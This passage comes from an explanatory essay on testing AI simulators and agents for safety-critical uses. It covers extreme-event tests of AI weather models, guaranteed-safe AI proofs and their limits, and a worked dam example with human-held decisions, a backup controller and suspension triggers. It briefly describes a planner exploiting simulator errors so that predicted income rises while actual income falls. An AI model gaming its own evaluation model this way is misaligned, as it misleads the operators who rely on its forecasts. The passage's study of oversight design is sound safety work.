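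Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of extrapolation in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained versions of the weather model FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015, leaving all category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones out of one version's training data. They tested the versions on category 5 cyclones, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023. All versions forecast global weather about equally well, but the one trained without strong cyclones could not forecast category 5 storms accurately. Versions whose training data lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean basin had some skill at forecasting them there, so the model could apply what it had learned from other basins.

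Later work fits this pattern. In a second 2025 study, Sun and colleagues examined the 2024 Dubai storm, which brought about twice the highest rainfall in the training data for that region. GraphCast forecast it eight days ahead. The researchers attributed this to similar or stronger storms elsewhere in the training data, and found no evidence that the model had extrapolated from weaker ones. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), by Zhongwei Zhang, Erich Fischer and colleagues, compared forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The European centre's physics-based model beat GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, whose errors grew as events broke records by wider margins.

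An evaluator can repeat the cyclone experiment with any simulator by removing the most extreme events from the training data, retraining, and testing on the removed events. Training on many rivers may also help a simulator predict a flood that is new to one of them, but not a flood larger than any on record anywhere.

### Guarantees from a verified model

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a proof might establish safety if trials cannot. In their scheme, a world model describes how actions affect the world, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the agent meets the specification in that model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm.

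Britain's research agency ARIA set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the tools for uses that include energy networks. Existing proofs mostly concern narrow systems. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions gave the required advice over whole ranges of inputs. The proofs cover only the networks' advice, not whether the sensors or the pilots will behave as expected.

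Andrew Dickson makes this objection in general form in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof concerns a model, and nobody can validate a model of an open environment in enough detail. Let $A$ be the event that the world stays within the model's assumptions. Then

$$\Pr(\text{harm})\le\Pr(\text{harm}\mid A)+\Pr(\text{not }A)$$

The proof can reduce the first term to zero, but the second still requires evidence about the world. If the only evidence is $n$ trials in which the assumptions held, the $3/n$ rule applies to the second term too.

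Supporters reply that the model can be conservative, giving a range wide enough to include every plausible outcome instead of predicting what will happen. A range of 0 to 20 units for tomorrow's inflow is a poor forecast, but it is much easier to defend than a prediction of 7. Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues take a related approach in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). They keep many theories that fit the data and judge each action by the plausible theory under which it looks most dangerous. The protection holds only if the theories considered include one that is close to the truth or more pessimistic than it.

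Another reply is to monitor the assumptions during use and switch to a simple backup controller when an observation contradicts them. This works if the backup still has time to prevent harm. Assuming a wider range of conditions makes the assumptions fail less often but leaves the agent fewer permitted actions. For an agent with access to the whole internet, a range wide enough to be safe might permit almost nothing. The approach suits a dam far better, because the water follows a simple balance and the operators control the only gates.

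### A reservoir above a town

Suppose a reservoir holds 100 million cubic metres when full, and the river below floods a town if the dam releases more than 10 million a day. A higher water level earns more from hydropower. An agent sets the gates every hour with a simulator trained on 40 years of records. The engineers have these test results:

- Inflow forecasts stay within tolerance for three days.
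- The simulated water level responds correctly to randomised releases.
- The simulator ranks five variants of the present operating rule correctly, but misranks two rules that keep the reservoir much fuller in autumn.
- When the planner compares more than 100 schedules per decision, predicted income continues to rise but actual income falls.
- When the engineers retrain the simulator without the ten largest floods, it predicts their peak inflow 30 per cent too low.

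The last result rules out using the simulator to judge the risk of overflow. The engineers instead use a conservative model based on the water balance, in which the new level equals the old level plus inflow minus release. The highest inflow on record is 15 million a day, but hydrologists set the limit at 20 million a day for three days and 10 million on other days, based on the heaviest rain the atmosphere could plausibly deliver. If the gates release 10 million a day throughout the storm, the level rises by at most $3\times(20-10)=30$ million. A reservoir that starts the storm below 70 million therefore cannot overflow unless the limit is wrong.

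But staff may need a day to free a jammed gate. With no release on the first day, the rise could reach $20+10+10=40$ million. The engineers therefore set the agent's ceiling at 60 million. A separate controller, which does not use the simulator, opens the gates to 10 million a day whenever the level exceeds the ceiling or inflow exceeds 10 million.

Within these limits, the agent may set hourly releases on its own while the reservoir holds between 30 and 60 million. It may plan up to three days ahead and compare at most 100 schedules. An error here costs some income, and the agent can correct it at the next decision.

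A person must decide whether to hold the level above 60 million, release more than 10 million a day, draw the reservoir below 30 million, or adopt a new autumn rule. Holding that much water or releasing it that fast can endanger the town. Drawing the reservoir that low may use up water that no one can replace before the next wet season, and the simulator has already failed on a new autumn rule. The agent may never change the backup controller or its own limits.

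A person adds little protection if they see only the simulator's forecast. The operator also needs the weather service's forecast, readings from the upstream river gauges and the hydrologists' own estimates. Thompson and Smith, in *Escape from model land*, argue that decisions are more robust when based on the best estimates of real quantities than on the optimum from an imperfect simulation. The operator should thus prefer an autumn rule that does acceptably across the hydrologists' range of inflows to the one that earns the most in the simulator.

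The agent should lose its permission at once, and the backup controller should take over the gates, when certain signals appear. One is an inflow above 15 million a day, which is outside the training data but still below the hydrologists' limit, so the backup has room to act. Another is a difference of more than 1 million between the measured level and the level calculated from a day's inflow and release, which probably means a sensor or a gate is faulty. A third is the loss of an upstream gauge.

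Slower changes, such as new drainage upstream, require a statistical check. About 10 in every 100 outcomes should fall outside the simulator's 90 per cent ranges. The engineers can suspend the agent if 18 or more do, which would happen by chance in about one check in 100 if the simulator were reliable and the misses independent. Collecting 100 three-day forecasts that do not overlap takes about ten months, so this check cannot replace the immediate signals. A growing gap between predicted and actual income is also a warning, because it suggests that the planner is exploiting new errors.

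Retraining the simulator also suspends the permission until the engineers repeat the tests, even if its forecasts improve. As with the ANYmal model, better forecasts do not guarantee a better policy.
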